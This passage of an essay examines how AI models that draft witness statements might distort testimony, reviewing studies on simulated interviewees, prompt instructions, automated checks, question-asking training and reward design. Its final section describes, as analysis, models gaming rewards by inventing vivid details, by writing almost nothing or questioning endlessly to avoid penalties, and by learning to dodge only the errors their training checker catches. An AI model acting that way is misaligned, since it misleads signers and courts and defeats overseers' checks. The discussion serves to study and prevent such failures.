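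A draft that met the standard would look almost the same as the notes. Even "my neighbour told me" would go slightly too far, because the neighbour may have said it to somebody else. With notes this short, the assistant should focus on asking a question, such as "What, if anything, did you see before the bang?"

The simulated witness in step 2 is a reasonable shortcut. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated interviewees with 450 real people, using five AI interviewers and three topics. The simulations predicted how the interviewers would score with real people, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions. But the simulated people were given traits such as poor memory or reluctance to share, not suggestibility. A simulated witness for this test would need to be suggestible, because the test has to show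 what happens when the assistant asks "Was the light red?" and the witness goes along with it.

Real interviewees also complained about repetition. One told an AI interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". A witness pressed like this might give in and guess, so the tester should count repeated questions too.

A model can do much of the scoring, but people need to check its scores. Ivey and colleagues found only moderate agreement between their AI judge and experts, about the same as the agreement among the experts themselves. The scoring instructions also matter, as they did for Fox and colleagues' medical notes, so developers should publish them with the scores.

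### Testing the people who sign

A good score on the draft doesn't show how the draft affects the signer. The missing experiment on memory, in which only some witnesses get AI drafts, would show that. It could also test the rules above by adding a third group whose assistant follows them. All three groups would answer questions about the event before any drafting and again a week after signing.

The main measure would be how many details that were in the draft but not in the signer's first account turn up in the signer's answers a week later. Some would turn up anyway, because people remember new things and guess. Suppose 12 of 100 people whose draft mentioned a cyclist report one a week later, as do 2 of 100 people who saw the same event but never saw the draft. The draft's effect would be 10 percentage points. The researchers should begin with an open question, because asking "Was there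 a cyclist?" could lead people to report one.

An ordinary assistant's errors may be too rare or too varied to give clear results, so a second version of the test could add errors deliberately. *An experimental examination of the effects of alcohol consumption* provides a model. Participants were interviewed seven days after an event. Just before the interview, they read an account of the event with six accurate details, six vague ones and six false ones. The vague details show what people say when nothing has misled them. The researchers also made 16 versions of the account, so that the same detail was false for some people and not for others. In a test of drafting, people should see the false details when they sign instead of just before the interview.

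### Telling the model to be faithful

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to change what the signer means. Röttger and colleagues tested this in their third study, which looked at AI's tendency to make political opinions look more extreme. They recruited 769 new writers, who gave the AI their reasons as bullet points. With no remedy, readers rated the writers 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI's paragraph instead of the writer's own. The researchers added 113 words to the model's instructions, describing the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. The figure fell only to 6.2, and this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

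They had more success by choosing among several drafts. They trained two *reward models*, which predict how people would rate a text. One predicted how extreme each AI draft would seem to readers. The other used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The software then picked the AI draft whose score was closest to the one predicted for the writer's paragraph. This cut the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

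But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Röttger and colleagues think this is because the chosen drafts also lost some qualities that writers wanted. The AI's boost to how confident the writer seemed shrank by 27.3%, and its boost to clarity by 26.9%. In a witness statement, losing the extra confidence would be an improvement, while losing clarity would be a real but tolerable drawback.

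The method can't be applied directly to testimony. The reward models were trained on thousands of paragraphs that readers had rated, and there seems to be no similar collection of rated witness statements. The models also predict only a reader's general impression, so a draft with an invented cyclist could still score well.

### Checking the draft with ordinary software

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, combined instructions with automatic checks. Their system rewrites resumes and has five layers:

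1. A list of release dates, so that a job that ended in 2019 doesn't acquire software from 2022.
2. A check for cloud computing services that the original job description didn't mention.
3. A count of jobs and bullet points, to catch anything the model has dropped.
4. Written rules in the prompt, such as not inventing companies or changing qualifications.
5. A second model that reviews the result and can reject it.

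If the model keeps failing the count, the software restores the missing original text. That is a good rule for testimony too, because the witness would keep their own words if a draft failed.

They tested different combinations on 25 made-up resumes, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, on its least random setting.

| Layers in use | Errors detected per resume |
|---|---|
| None | 2.48 |
| Prompt rules only | 0.00 |
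| Prompt rules and dates | 0.12 |
| Prompt rules, dates and cloud services | 0.08 |
| Prompt rules, dates, cloud services and counts | 0.16 |
| All five | 0.12 |

The prompt rules alone removed every detected error, which seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues' result. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies measured different things. Indukuri and Agrawal checked for anachronisms, cloud services, lost bullet points and changed companies or job titles, so their checks could not detect an invented achievement. Takano's judge checked for any unsupported claim, and by that measure a similar prompt was much less successful.

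The difference between 0.00 and 0.12 is only three errors across 25 resumes. Indukuri and Agrawal suggest that two of the three were false alarms in which the model had merely reworded a job title, such as changing "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst". An employer might disagree, since a lead analyst may be in charge of other people, and the person who signs the resume would have to defend the new title.

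All five layers together also cut the errors of two other models, from 5.36 per resume to 0.04 and from 4.44 to 0.12. However, most of the original errors involved cloud services, and the system used the same code to remove those errors and to count them afterwards, so it was bound to find none. The anachronisms are better evidence because a separate check counted them. On the first model's most random setting, the full system reduced them from eight to four.

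Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that prompt rules are not enough for weaker models or more random settings. That is plausible, but they did not test the prompt rules alone under those conditions.

Similar checks could work on a witness statement, although nobody has tested them. Ordinary software could flag any name, number, time or vehicle in the draft that isn't in the notes, and any "I think" in the notes that is missing from the draft. It would catch the cyclist and the red light, but it would probably miss the change from "my neighbour said" to "I saw", because detecting that takes some understanding of the sentence.

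### Training a model to ask

A model that lacks a fact should ask for it, and training can encourage this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, gave a small open model professional writing tasks, such as planning maths lessons, with part of the information hidden. The small model could ask up to five questions, and a second model answered them from the hidden text. A question earned one point if the answer used any of that text, and none otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document.

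The documents met an average of 65% of the requirements with the trained model's questions and 50% with the untrained model's. Training a model to imitate sample conversations lowered its score to 46%.

This reward would need changes for testimony. It would give "Was the light red?" the same point as "What can you tell me about the light?" The simulated user also had the hidden information, whereas a witness often doesn't know the answer. A better reward would give points only for details the witness volunteers, and would treat "I don't know" as a good answer. The human judges in this study also favoured questions that inspired creative thinking, which a witness should avoid.

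Training can also improve how models express doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each sentence a confidence score that matched the model's own confidence. The researchers estimated that confidence from how consistent the model's answers were. The models learned more from answers in which they also judged correctly how well their scores matched. Another model then turned the scores into phrases such as "probably".

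But the confidence in a witness statement has to be the witness's. A model might output "red" every time because cars that cause collisions at junctions have often run a red light, and then drop the witness's "I think" because its answers were consistent. Liu and colleagues' method is better suited to the message that accompanies a draft, where the assistant speaks for itself and could say it isn't sure whether the witness saw the car before the bang. For the statement, a developer could use the signer's certainty as the target instead. The assistant should then keep the signer's exact wording, because "I think" and "probably" may not mean the same thing to that person.

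### What the reward pays for

Developers commonly train models on what people prefer, and Röttger and colleagues think this is the most likely source of the distortions they found. Users may be right that a stronger draft serves them better. In another of their studies, readers could share 20p with a paragraph's writer, and they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. They gave 2.49p more where AI had most changed how the writer came across.

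A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose the reward for a draft is

*R* = *P* − λ*U*

where *P* is the chance that the user prefers the draft to their own text, *U* is the average number of claims that a checker marks as unsupported, and λ is the penalty for each one. The values of *P* for the first two drafts below come from Röttger and colleagues' preference rates, rounded. The other numbers are invented for illustration. The faithful draft has a *U* of 0.1 because even a careful model slips occasionally, and the checker sometimes flags a claim by mistake.

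| Draft | *P* | *U* | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with an invented cyclist | 0.59 | 1 | **0.59** | −0.41 | −4.41 |
| Faithful | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.49 | **0.39** | −0.01 |
| Almost empty | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.05** |

Training favours the draft with the cyclist when there is no penalty, and the faithful draft when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 5, the model does best by writing almost nothing, because any substantive claim carries some risk. It could also keep asking questions and never produce a draft, especially if each question earns a point, as in Huang and colleagues' training.

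In this example, the faithful draft wins for any penalty between about 0.11 and 4.4. This wide range depends on the checker's accuracy. If the checker wrongly flagged one claim in every faithful draft, *U* would be at least 1 for both the faithful draft and the strong one, and no penalty could make the faithful draft win.

A penalty for omissions would keep the empty draft from outscoring the faithful one. If each of the five points in the witness's notes lowered the score by 0.1 when the draft left it out, a draft that omitted all five would fall to −0.45, below the faithful draft even when λ is 5. A small penalty for each question after the first few would discourage excessive questioning, though it should be lower for testimony than for emails.

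The penalty also has to cover changes to how certain the signer is, how they know something, and who is speaking. Otherwise the model could learn to leave out the cyclist and still write "I saw the blue car speed through a red light". The checker used to train the model shouldn't also grade it, because the model can learn to avoid only the errors that checker detects and would then get a perfect score.
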